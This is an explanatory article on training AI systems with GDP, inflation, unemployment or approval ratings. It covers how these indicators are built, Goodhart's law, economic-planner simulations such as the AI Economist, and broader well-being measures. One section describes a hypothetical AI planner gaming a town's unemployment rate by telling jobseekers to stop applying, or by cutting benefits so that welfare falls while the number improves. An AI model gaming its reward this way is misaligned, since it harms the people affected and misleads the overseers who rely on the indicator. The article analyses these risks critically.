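# Training AI on GDP, inflation, unemployment or public approval: gaming, selection effects and the gap from welfare

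## Societal indicators and how they can train an AI

A societal indicator is a published number that summarises the state of a society. The best known are gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation rate, the unemployment rate and, in politics, a leader's approval rating. Governments and central banks have used such numbers to guide policy for decades, and voters judge governments by them. Some researchers now want AI systems to learn from them too. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of machine learning by trial and error, list economic indicators among the real-world signals that could train future systems.

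People ultimately care about welfare, meaning how well their lives go. Welfare can't be measured directly, so policymakers use these indicators as proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for it. As the philosopher Sven Neth writes in *Against Proxy Optimization*, "We care about welfare but measure GDP." An AI system trained on an indicator would learn to improve the number that statisticians calculate, so the way they calculate it matters. The examples below are American because US agencies document their methods in detail.

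### How the four indicators are built

GDP is the market value of the goods and services a country produces. Economists mostly follow "real" GDP growth, which removes the effect of price changes. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates GDP from surveys, tax records and other business and administrative data. Much of this data arrives late, so the earliest estimates use partial data, and trend projections where the data do not yet exist (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2024). The first estimate appears about 30 days after a quarter ends, the second at about 60 days and the third at about 90. BEA then revises the figures every autumn, and more thoroughly about every five years.

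The first and third estimates of U.S. GDP growth differed by an average of 0.52 percentage points from 2000 to 2024, though these early revisions have shrunk by more than half since 2010–2014 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *The Reliability of BEA Statistics*, 2026). Revisions from the first estimate to the latest one are larger, averaging 1.2 points (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2023), which is a lot for an economy that typically grows by two or three percent a year. The early figures still get the direction of change right about 95 percent of the time.

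GDP omits the unpaid cooking, cleaning and care that people do for their own families, because there is no transaction for the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) to track. According to Brookings' *GDP as a measure of economic well-being*, current methods may also miss part of what consumers gain from new and improved goods. *BEA's Economic Accounts, Part 3* (2026) lists other totals besides GDP, such as final sales to private domestic purchasers, which excludes government spending, net exports and changes in firms' inventories. Extra public spending adds directly to GDP but not to these final sales, so an AI trained on GDP and one trained on final sales could learn to favor quite different budgets.

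Consumer-price inflation is the rate at which the Consumer Price Index (CPI) rises. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects about 94,000 prices and 8,000 rents a month, according to its *Consumer Price Index Data Sources*, and weights them by what households spend on each kind of item. The weights lag behind current spending, and the 2023 index used spending from 2021. The main index comes out around the middle of the following month and is final when issued. BLS's *Consumer Price Index Frequently Asked Questions* explains that revisions would be costly for users because pensions, tax brackets and contracts depend on the index. The chained CPI, a variant that accounts more fully for shoppers switching to other goods when prices change, takes BLS 10 to 12 months to finalise.

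The CPI covers only what urban households buy for their own consumption. It excludes farm households and people in rural areas. It also excludes free goods, environmental quality, leisure time and free government services, so cleaner air or a shorter working week would not change it. The index also omits houses and shares, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats as investments (*Consumer Price Index Concepts*).

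The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people who have jobs or are looking for one) that has no job. Interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month and ask what each member did during one particular week. They never ask whether anyone is unemployed. A computer classifies each person from the answers, using rules that the Bureau of Labor Statistics sets out in *How the Government Measures Unemployment*. Anyone who did any paid work that week counts as employed. People count as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks, for example by sending an application (people waiting for recall from a temporary layoff need not have looked). Attending a training course does not count as looking. The headline rate leaves out people who want a job but have given up looking, because they are outside the labour force,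 and it does not measure the quality of jobs.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes each month's unemployment rate early in the following month. Its *The Employment Situation* (2026) for February, which gave a rate of 4.4 percent, came out on 6 March. Revisions are modest and come mainly from new population estimates and updated seasonal adjustment. The sample is a bigger weakness than the revisions. Over 15 years, response rates have fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s in percent, and each respondent now represents about 3,500 people. A tenth of a percentage point on the unemployment rate is roughly 170,000 people, so a net change of fewer than 50 answers can shift the published rate by that much, as BLS told Congress in its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). There was no survey for October 2025 because of the federal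 shutdown, so BLS prints a dash for that month. Comparisons with a year earlier are therefore missing for October 2026 as well, as the Atlanta Fed pointed out in *More than missing data* (2026).

Approval ratings come from opinion polls, and no official body in the United States compiles them. Pollsters ask a sample of adults whether they approve of how the president is handling the job, then weight the answers so the sample resembles the population in age, education and other traits. In a typical recent poll, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,103 adults between 20 and 26 April 2026 and published the results on 1 May (Shepard, Kiley and colleagues, 2026, *Trump Loses Ground on Several Personal Traits as Approval Rating Slips*). It found 34 percent approval, with a margin of error of plus or minus 1.6 points.

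That margin covers only random sampling error. The response rate was 3 percent, counting refusals and dropouts at every stage of recruitment. The Pew Research Center (2020) estimates that a poll's real error is often about double the stated one, and Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, reached the same figure from 10,443 election polls. Results from different pollsters can vary even more. Two polls in June 2025 put President Trump's approval at 54 and 38 percent, a gap that Draeger (2025), in *Why Do Polls Differ So Much on Trump Job Approval?*, attributes to differences in method. Pollsters rarely revise a published rating, but they can abandon the series. Gallup ended its presidential approval ratings in February 2026 after more than eight decades, as Axios reported in *Gallup's presidential approval ratings poll is ending after eight decades* (2026).

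The omissions in approval ratings are harder to list, because respondents can answer on any grounds. In the poll by Shepard and colleagues, 68 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican approved, compared with 5 percent on the Democratic side. Both groups live in the same economy under the same president, so the rating reflects much besides how people's lives are going.

### Reward and reinforcement learning

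Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that behaviour that led to a higher reward becomes more likely.

Take a program that chooses each year between two tax schedules, A and B, in a toy economy, with that year's growth as its reward. It keeps an estimate of what each schedule earns, starting at zero. After every year it moves the estimate for the schedule it used halfway towards the reward it received:

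new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward − old estimate)

The program tries schedule A, growth is 1 percent, and the estimate for A becomes 0.5. It tries B, growth is 3 percent, and the estimate for B becomes 1.5. Suppose the program usually picks the schedule with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other. It will pick B next, and a second year of 3 percent growth raises that estimate to 2.25. Within a few years it chooses B nearly every time. Nothing in the formula refers to households or to the reason growth was higher. If the statistics office had recorded 3 percent by mistake, the program would still have settled on B.

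Modern systems replace the two estimates with a large neural network, but the reward has the same role. In the example, the program is a planner, an AI system that sets policy in a real or simulated economy. Its reward is also grounded, meaning it comes from measured consequences in the world. Much of chatbot training instead uses judgements of the answers, made by people or by models trained to imitate their ratings. An approval rating combines the two, since it is a measured result that consists entirely of judgements. Optimisation pressure on the reward increases when a system searches harder for high values, or when someone sifts through more candidates to find one that scores well.

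### Three routes from an indicator to an AI system

Simulation is the most developed way to train an AI on societal indicators. Researchers build a model economy with artificial workers, firms or consumers, let an AI planner set taxes or interest rates in it, and compute the reward from the simulated output, equality or inflation. They have trained planners this way since at least 2020. The problems described on the previous pages don't arise in a simulation, because the computer calculates simulated GDP exactly and immediately, but the artificial households may not behave like real ones. Some teams fit the model economy to past national statistics before training starts, but the planner still acts only inside the model.

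The second possibility is to take the reward from the real world. The system acts or advises, the statistics office publishes a figure, and that figure is used to update the system. Companies already train on narrower real-world feedback, such as clicks, viewing time and whether software passes its tests. As of December 2026, however, there is no known public example of an AI system trained with live national statistics as its reward. Economists do train forecasting models on GDP and inflation data, but those models are scored on how accurately they predict the figures, so the training doesn't reward them for pushing the figures up.

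An indicator can also shape AI systems without being used in training. Developers, firms and governments choose which systems to keep, copy and pay for, and if they choose by an indicator, the systems that remain will be those that did well on it. Selection by benchmark scores, user numbers and revenue is routine. Selection by national indicators is still hypothetical, with no well-documented case of a government keeping or dropping an AI system because of changes in GDP or unemployment.

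### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two warnings about steering by numbers date from the 1970s, long before anyone thought of training an AI on them.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist then advising the Bank of England, argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers put pressure on it for purposes of control. Economists had found a stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and the interest rate, and officials hoped to use it to control the growth of the money supply by setting the interest rate. But after a 1971 reform freed banks to compete for deposits and loans, the money supply grew much faster than the equations implied. The relation had held under the old rules and broke down when they changed, without anyone cheating. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats Goodhart's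 idea as a precursor of the Lucas critique, the argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes.

Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it attracts corruption and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. The distortion is the more worrying effect. A school that drills pupils for a test makes their scores a less reliable measure of learning, and may also teach them less.

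Most people quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is handy, but it doesn't distinguish between failures that have different causes.

### Gaming, welfare decoupling and selection effects

A hypothetical town has a labour force of 1,000 people, of whom 80 are unemployed, so its unemployment rate is 8 percent. The town puts an AI system in charge of its employment policy and rewards the system for lowering that rate.

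Suppose the system enrols 20 jobseekers in a full-time training course and tells them to stop applying for jobs until it ends. Under the American definitions they are no longer looking for work, so they drop out of the labour force. The unemployment rate falls from 8 percent (80 out of 1,000) to 6.1 percent (60 out of 980), although no more people have jobs. This is gaming, which means improving an indicator through its recording, definition, timing or rules without the improvement it is meant to show. The crudest form is outright falsification, which some governments have practised.

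Now suppose the system cuts benefits so sharply that the same 20 people take the first job they are offered, for a few badly paid hours a week, and end up poorer than they were while searching. Any paid work counts as employment, so the unemployment rate is 60 out of 1,000, or exactly 6 percent. The figure is accurate because these people are employed. This is welfare decoupling, in which an accurately measured indicator improves while welfare stalls or falls.

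In the last version, the town tries ten job programmes, one a year, and none has any effect. Unemployment still changes from year to year as factories open and close, and the town keeps the programme that ran in the best year. If chance typically shifts the rate by half a point (one standard deviation), the best of the ten programmes will on average appear to have cut unemployment by nearly 0.8 points. The fall was real and the new jobs may be good ones, but the programme did not create them, and its expected effect next year is zero. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because someone picked, kept or counted systems, policies or people according to the indicator.

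These problems need different remedies. Tighter definitions and audits help against gaming but don't address the badly paid jobs, which only data on incomes or living standards would reveal. A second trial, or a comparison with similar towns, would show that the lucky programme's result was due to chance, but the benefit cut would still look like a success because it lowers unemployment every time.

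### Four positions

Researchers who study these dangers reach four broad conclusions. Some think AI should still learn from measured outcomes, because training on human judgement limits a system to what people can already recognise, and people can correct a badly chosen measure as they go. Others would use indicators only after improving and combining them, and would limit how hard any system may optimise the result. A more pessimistic group argues that every indicator captures only part of welfare, so strong enough optimisation will eventually come at the expense of the rest. And some think the choice of reward matters less than it seems, because competition between firms and between states will favour whichever systems raise the numbers, whatever their designers intended.

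## The case for training AI on measured outcomes

Suppose a finance ministry trains an AI system to draft tax reforms, and a panel of economists scores each draft before parliament votes on it. The panel can reward only what it recognises as good, so a reform that would work for reasons the economists have overlooked gets a low score, and the system learns to stop proposing reforms like it. If the reward had been based on what happened to people's incomes afterwards, the system would have learned to propose more of them.

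In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the general case for training AI on measured outcomes. When developers train chatbots, an expert typically judges the system's actions before seeing their consequences. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" and think it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system can't discover strategies that the expert underrates.

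They illustrate the point with the history of science. An AI trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these views by forming hypotheses, running experiments and looking at the results. A system that only imitates people cannot correct its views this way.

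The concrete evidence for training on outcomes comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians and produced another hundred million by trial and error, using a proof checker to test its attempts. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Training rewarded both programs for the outcome, a won game or a valid proof, and both developed methods that nobody had taught them.

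Economic policy is a harder case. A proof checker gives the right answer every time, within moments, but no statistics office can do that for a tax reform. Silver and Sutton accept that earlier systems of this kind never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems where the right reward is unclear.

They answer that the world is full of usable signals, and they list dozens of candidates for grounded rewards, including profit, exam results, climate metrics, income and "economic indicators". They don't say which indicators they mean or how a system would learn from them, and most of their worked examples are much smaller in scale. For instance, a health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. The example closest to a national statistic is a scientific system that tries to reduce global warming, with a reward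 based on measured carbon dioxide levels.

People's own reports can also be grounded. A diner who says a cake was tasty is reporting a consequence, while an expert who approves the recipe is predicting one. By the same reasoning, a household's report that it can now pay its bills would count as grounded feedback on a tax cut, but an economist's forecast that the cut will help would not.

### Rewards that people can correct

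A system that pursued a single number indefinitely would be hard to steer, so Silver and Sutton sketch a scheme with two levels. A user states a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a reward function turns it into a mix of measured signals, such as heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. At the lower level, the system learns by trial and error to increase the resulting reward. At the upper level, the user says how satisfied they are, and this feedback changes the mix.

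In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × signal 1 + w₂ × signal 2 + …

The reward is a weighted sum of the signals. The system adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward while the weights stay fixed, and the user's feedback adjusts the weights. Silver and Sutton suggest replacing the sum with a neural network, which could combine the signals in more complicated ways.

A government could in principle use the same arrangement. Suppose it asks for higher living standards, and the reward is at first only GDP growth. GDP rises, but people report that they work longer hours and that their pay increases go to rent. Their complaints would then shift weight in the reward from GDP to, say, income after housing costs. The system still learns only from measured results, and the public has a say in which results count.

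This is the strongest part of the proposal because it answers the complaint that any single indicator leaves things out. The designers don't have to find the perfect measure in advance. Silver and Sutton compare the process to the way people set goals for each other and change them when someone games the system or neglects long-term well-being. They argue that even in the thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips, signs of human concern would change the reward before production got that far.

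They also think that learning from the physical world is inherently limited in speed, since a system must wait for the consequences of its actions. An AI that learned from GDP would also have to wait for the figures to be published, which would slow its learning but give people time to object.

The scheme works only if people notice the harm, trace it to the system and complain before it becomes irreversible. Silver and Sutton say the reward is not guaranteed to perfectly match what people want. They add that people have fewer chances to step in when systems act on their own for long periods, and that systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has replied that the plan leaves the central alignment problem unsolved. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

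### A simulated economy with an AI planner

The best-known test of a planner that learns from economic outcomes is a simulation. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built a small world in which four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Low-skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, and high-skilled workers learned to buy materials and build, although nobody had programmed these occupations.

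Each run lasts 10 tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal rate, the tax on each extra coin earned, for each of seven income brackets. Rates range from 0 to 100 percent in five-point increments. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and shares it out equally. The planner can observe prices, possessions and past incomes, but not skill. Real governments can't directly observe how much people are able to earn either, so they tax what people actually earn.

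The workers and the planner both learn by reinforcement learning, with different goals. Each worker maximises its utility after tax:

utility = (C^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

Here C is the number of coins the worker holds after tax, L is the total labour it has done, and η (eta) sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. In the preprint of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) set η at 0.23. With that value, a worker's first 100 coins add about 45 units of utility and the next 100 add about 32. Building a house takes 2.1 units of labour, so a rich worker has less reason to build another than a poor worker does.

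The planner maximises social welfare, and its reward at each step is the change in social welfare since the step before. Zheng and colleagues tried two definitions. One multiplies equality by productivity:

social welfare = equality × productivity

equality = 1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini index

productivity = the sum of all workers' coins

N is the number of workers. The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality, and the factor in front of it scales equality from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. Suppose four workers hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins. Their Gini index is 0.25, equality is 0.67 and productivity is 100, so social welfare is about 67. If heavier taxes left each worker with 20 coins, productivity would fall to 80 but equality would rise to 1, so social welfare would be 80. A planner with this objective would therefore choose the heavier taxes, even though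 they reduce the economy's output by a fifth.

The other definition, which Zheng and colleagues call utilitarian, adds up the workers' utilities with weights:

social welfare = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_N u_N, with each weight proportional to 1/C

The weights sum to 1, and a worker with 10 coins counts four times as much as a worker with 40. This objective therefore favours the poor more than a plain utilitarian sum, which would count everyone equally.

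Productivity is the closest measure to GDP in this world. Of the tax systems that Zheng and colleagues compared, having no tax always gave the highest productivity and the lowest equality. A planner rewarded only for productivity would therefore have had an incentive to abolish income tax. The gains reported below depend on the researchers' decision to reward something broader.

### How the planner learns

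Training the workers and the planner at once is unstable because each change in taxes alters what the workers should do, and their changing behaviour alters which taxes work best. Untrained workers are a particular problem because most actions require labour and few bring income. If they explore at random under heavy taxes, they can settle on doing nothing, and the planner then learns from an economy in which nobody works.

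Zheng and colleagues dealt with this through learning curricula, which start with an easy version of a task and make it progressively harder. The workers first learn in a world without taxes, where the penalty for labour rises gradually to its full level. Taxes come later, with a cap on rates that starts at 10 percent and rises.

They also used entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to what a system maximises. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of its choices:

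entropy = −E[log π(a | o)]

π(a | o) is the probability that the system takes action a after observing o, and E is the average over its choices. Entropy is high when the system spreads its choices widely and zero when it always does the same thing. A large bonus early in training keeps the planner's taxes highly random, so the workers learn to cope with many different tax schedules. The bonus then shrinks, and the planner begins to optimise after about 30 million steps of a training phase that lasts a billion. When the researchers shrank the bonus too quickly, the planner failed to improve.

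### What the planner achieved

Zheng and colleagues first checked the method on a problem with a known answer. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best marginal tax rate in a simple economy where the government sets taxes once and people then decide once how much to work:

tax rate at income z = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight the government gives to people who earn more than z. The term a compares the number of people earning around z with the number earning more, and e is the elasticity, which measures how strongly incomes respond to tax. If G is 0.4, a is 2 and e is 0.5, the best rate is 37.5 percent. If incomes respond twice as strongly, with e at 1, the best rate falls to about 23 percent.

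In a one-step economy with 100 workers, the planner learned nearly the same tax schedule as the formula gives, and social welfare did not differ significantly between the two. The planner was trained without the formula, so this is good evidence that the training method can find the right answer where one exists.

In the larger world, with four workers, the planner beat the Saez tax formula by more than 8 percent on the utilitarian objective and by more than 12 percent on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains fell to about 2 percent and 8.6 percent. The planner achieved these gains even though high earners learned to lower their tax bills by moving income between years.

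For the comparison, Zheng and colleagues searched for the elasticity that made the Saez tax perform best and used that value, around 3, instead of a standard statistical estimate of about 0.87.

The formula falls short because it assumes that each person's response to tax affects no one else. In the four-worker world, only the most skilled builder earns enough to pay the second-highest rate. When that rate rises, the builder buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the poorest workers earn less from selling materials. The planner could learn about this effect because its reward was based on the whole economy. This is a small example of what Silver and Sutton hope for, a system that improves on the experts' theory by learning from consequences.

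The ranking of the taxes still depended heavily on the objective. The Saez tax always beat a stylised version of the US federal income tax on the utilitarian measure, but the federal tax often came out ahead on equality times productivity. Better optimisation can't determine which measure a government should use.

### How far the simulation carries over

Zheng and colleagues write that their results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". They chose skills and labour costs so that incomes would roughly match the American distribution of 2018, but they did not otherwise base the simulation on real data. It has few workers, who all act rationally in their own interests, and it leaves out most of the choices and costs that real people face. The researchers could not explain the tax schedules intuitively. They also warn that someone could use a future, larger version to increase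 inequality and avoid responsibility by pointing to the AI's recommendation.

Repeated training runs in the same world produced similar tax schedules, but different worlds produced quite different ones. In one set of maps, water cut off part of the population from the wood. Moving the two most skilled builders across the water made tax rates higher for high earners than for low earners, instead of lower. A planner trained on an inaccurate model of a country could therefore produce consistent results across training runs and still recommend the wrong policy.

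*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and related work and broadly favours it. The paper argues that economists can solve only simplified models by hand, while neural networks can search an almost unlimited range of policies. In auctions, for example, economists worked out more than 40 years ago how a seller can earn the most from a single item, but the problem with two or more items is still largely unsolved. A neural network called RegretNet reproduced the known solutions and earned more than earlier methods in cases where nobody knows the best design. Members of the AI Economist team later used their system to look for pandemic policies that limit deaths without too large a fall in employment. A separate project, Democratic AI, trained a system on people's votes.

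Even so, Tacchetti and colleagues find the AI Economist's taxes hard to imagine in practice, although one of them, David Parkes, also co-wrote the AI Economist paper. By their account, marginal rates were above 50 percent at every income level and as high as 80 percent for people on lower incomes. They suggest that simulated workers may respond to tax differently from real people, who use rules of thumb and dislike losses. They conclude that the field is still largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

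*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) similarly concludes that reinforcement learning's successes depend on accurate simulators, and that older methods usually do as well or better on problems small enough for exact calculation. The case for a learning planner is therefore strongest where the economy is too complicated to solve exactly, which is also where a simulator is hardest to check.

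### Planning with a simulator fitted to American data

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of realism by fitting a simulated economy to US data. The simulated households learned how much to spend and work from interviews conducted between 2014 and 2018 for a government survey of American consumers. The researchers then adjusted the rest of the model until its output, consumption, debt and other totals resembled the actual figures for 2015 to 2019.

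The resulting model tracks the real economy fairly well in calm years. Its one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were all within 0.8 percent of the actual values. It did not predict the slump of 2020, but it responded plausibly when Mi and colleagues imposed one by cutting working hours by 8 percent for that year. Simulated output fell, then grew by 5.2 percent in 2021, compared with 6.1 percent in reality.

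They then gave the simulator to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and asked it to set tax policy to raise GDP. The language model proposed several policies, tried them out in the simulator and picked one based on the results. For comparison, the same language model also chose policies without trying them out. The experiment used GDP to choose among proposals, not to update the language model, so it tests selecting policies by an indicator more than training on one.

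By 2025, simulated GDP was 8.89 percent higher with the simulator than without it. In a version with an epidemic in 2020, which reduced working hours and productivity, the gain was 10.29 percent. Similar experiments with pension policy gave gains of only 2 to 3 percent.

The extra GDP came mainly from extra work. The planner generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes, which let people keep more of what they earned, and total hours rose by 13.29 percent without the epidemic and 15.28 percent with it. Hours grew more than GDP, so output per hour was about 4 percent lower in both cases.

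Mi and colleagues report no welfare figure for these GDP runs, so it is unclear whether the simulated households were better off. After-tax income and consumption rose, which should help. But in the basic household model the researchers describe, utility falls as people work more, and the less progressive taxes may have spread the gains unevenly.

A separate experiment suggests that the difference between GDP and welfare matters. When Mi and colleagues asked the language model to maximise social welfare, it used the simulator to arrive at higher and more progressive taxes, whereas aiming at GDP in this simulated economy had led to tax cuts. Compared with the language model's choices for the same welfare goal without the simulator, welfare in the final year was 34.40 percent higher, hours were 12.39 percent lower and GDP was 11.11 percent lower. The sizes of the welfare and GDP changes aren't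 comparable, because utility has no natural unit, but their directions are informative.

The size of the GDP gain is also doubtful. It depends on how people adjust their working hours when taxes change, which the simulator predicts poorly. In data from 2020 to 2024, its typical error for a household was 94 percent of the normal spread in those adjustments. Guessing the average adjustment for every household would have given an error of about 100 percent. Some of these errors will cancel out across the population. But the planner picked its policies for their high simulated GDP, and the researchers measured the gain in the same simulator, so any policy that looked good because of a flaw in the simulator would have had an advantage.

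### The human alternative

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, start from governments as they are, whereas critics of AI planners often compare them with an ideal government. They write that policymakers' incentives often don't match the public's interests, and may favour special interests or re-election. Votes and donations are proxies too, and a minister who cuts taxes before an election is optimising one of them, though ministers rarely admit this. An AI planner's objective is at least written down, so other people can inspect it and test it in a simulation before anyone's taxes change.

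This argument lowers the standard for using measured outcomes, since an indicator need only be a better guide than the incentives that now drive policy. It does not show that indicators meet that standard. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research on politicians' incentives but do not directly compare human and AI policymakers.

In the Social Environment Design proposal, the public first votes on the planner's objective. The planner then sets the rules of the economy, such as tax rates, to maximise that objective. People live and work under those rules for a while, and then they vote again. The repeated vote serves much the same purpose as user feedback in Silver and Sutton's scheme, except that a whole population has to agree on one objective.

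Zhang and colleagues give three examples of objectives that could appear on the ballot. The utilitarian one adds up everyone's utility, this time with equal weights. The Nash objective multiplies the utilities together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of people, which penalises very low values. The egalitarian objective looks only at the worst-off person. In a made-up society of two people with three possible policies, each objective picks a different winner:

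| Policy | Utilities of the two people | Utilitarian (sum) | Nash (root of product) | Egalitarian (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 9 | **10** | 3.0 | 1 |
| B | 3 and 6 | 9 | **4.2** | 3 |
| C | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4.0 | **4** |

As a demonstration, Zhang and colleagues built a game in which players pick apples. If the players strip an area bare, its apples never grow back, so each player's short-term interest conflicts with the group's. A planner taxes and redistributes the harvest every 50 steps. The players vote on whether the planner should aim for productivity or equality, and its reward is the change in the winning objective.

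The framework leaves some hard problems open. Voters may misreport their preferences to get a better result for themselves, and Zhang and colleagues leave to future work how far a planner can prevent this. The formal model also lets the planner's own preferences influence the objective, and allows an entirely selfish planner that maximises its revenue. Whoever draws up the list of objectives also has power, because people can vote only for what is on it.

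A more basic difficulty is that all three formulas depend on everyone's utility, which a simulation can calculate but no statistics office publishes. The AI Economist's utilitarian planner also relied on simulated utility. Outside a simulation, a planner would have to use proxies for utility, and success in simulated economies is little evidence of how reliable those proxies would be.

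## The case for better indicators and limited optimisation

Many economists and some AI researchers think proxies cause trouble because people choose crude ones, such as GDP, and tell systems to push them as high as possible. Statisticians could instead measure more of what people value, and engineers could limit how hard a system optimises the resulting indicator.

### Broader measures of progress

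Doubts about GDP are as old as the statistic. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from them, as the Center for Global Development recalls in *Beyond GDP*. In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, point out that GDP rises when companies fell a forest or clean up an oil spill.

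The best-known proposal for broader indicators came in 2009 from a commission set up by the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, and led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. The commission recommended looking at household income and consumption more than production, and at how evenly they are distributed. It also called for figures on health, education, work, political voice, social ties, the environment and insecurity, along with people's own reports of how their lives are going. It warned against combining all these into one number, which it compared to a gauge that is no help to a driver because it adds the car's speed to the fuel left in the tank.

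The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) takes the same approach. It proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators to complement GDP, many of them from the Sustainable Development Goals that countries already report on. The World Happiness Foundation's *The Compass and the Shadow Map* lists the four groups of indicators: foundational principles, current well-being, equity and inclusion, and sustainability and resilience. In June 2026, member states were still discussing the scope of the next steps, according to the United Nations.

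Some countries have had dashboards for years. Iceland has 39 well-being indicators, and Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon cite its extension of parental leave to 12 months as an example of the policies that go with them. But they led the governments they praise, and a country can extend parental leave without a dashboard.

Officials designed these dashboards for people to read. A learning system needs a single reward, so somebody would have to decide how much a year of life expectancy is worth in income or clean air. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has an Inclusive Growth Index that covers the economy, income distribution, living conditions and environmental sustainability. An index like this could serve directly as a reward, but only because its designers have already chosen the weights.

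A broader set of indicators also takes longer to update. The UK's Office for National Statistics publishes 59 measures of national well-being once a year but only seven every quarter (*Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being*, 2026). A system trained on the full set would get one reward a year.

### Choosing measures with the people affected

In the Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, Jonathan Stray argues that the people an AI system affects should help choose what it optimises. Stray reasons that companies already optimise on a huge scale, usually for engagement or efficiency, so refusing to measure well-being leaves those goals in place.

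Under Stray's scheme, a team and the people affected first choose a measure of well-being, such as answers to the survey question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" The team then looks for a proxy that it can measure among those people and estimate for actions the system has not yet taken. For example, a program that ranks posts has to score thousands of them before showing any, so nobody can survey their effects in advance. The team judges its own work by the proxy and may write it into the system's objective. The team keeps checking both measures for gaming and side effects, and replaces them when conditions change.

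A tax planner would need the same kind of estimate. Before choosing a tax schedule, it would have to predict how each option would affect, say, life satisfaction. If it were trained on those predictions, the reward would no longer be fully grounded. Regular surveys could correct the predictions, but only after people had lived under the taxes.

Stray also suggests narrower measures. A platform for gig workers could track how much their income varies from week to week and allocate work to reduce that variation. An online shop could track carbon emissions per unit of revenue and make low-carbon products easier to find.

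The evidence comes from a few companies. YouTube spent several years trying to reach a billion hours of viewing a day, but it also suppressed clickbait and later added measures of user satisfaction and social responsibility. Engagement fell when YouTube penalised clickbait, then recovered within months. This suggests a company can change its objective without ruining its business, but it doesn't show that viewers were better off. YouTube has not said exactly what the new measures were. Facebook published no evaluation of whether its 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" improved well-being.

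Stray admits that nobody knows how to ask a billion users what a system should optimise. A national government at least has elections, which it could use for the votes on objectives that Zhang and colleagues propose.

### Flourishing and long-term well-being

Two proposals from 2026 bring well-being measures closer to AI training. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, define flourishing as a weighted sum of six kinds of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. Surveys would supply part of the data. Because surveys are slow and expensive, the researchers would add records such as health-care use, debt, volunteering and air quality. They then add flourishing to an ordinary commercial objective:

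reward = α × Π + β × F

Π is profit, engagement, efficiency or output, F is flourishing, and α and β set how much each counts. Ruan and colleagues expect β to approach 1 if AI makes goods abundant.

A sum like this can hide serious losses. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the six kinds of well-being have equal weights. A system that raises output by 15 points and lowers relational well-being by 12 reduces F by only 2, so its reward still rises by 6.5. Ruan and colleagues therefore add separate conditions. They say an organisation should normally expand its use of an AI system only if total flourishing is higher than it would otherwise have been, no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold and no group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold under other reasonable weights, and no feasible alternative should do better.

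They illustrate this with an imaginary firm that introduces AI across about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 percent and errors fall by 12 percent, but workers report less autonomy, security and meaning. This would be a success in an ordinary business case, but under the proposed rules the firm would have to redesign the jobs first.

Nobody has tried the framework in practice yet, and Ruan and colleagues describe it as a decision aid, "not as a ready-made universal reward function". Some of their data would also be hard to interpret. For example, they note that sickness absence can rise because conditions have worsened or because people have better access to support.

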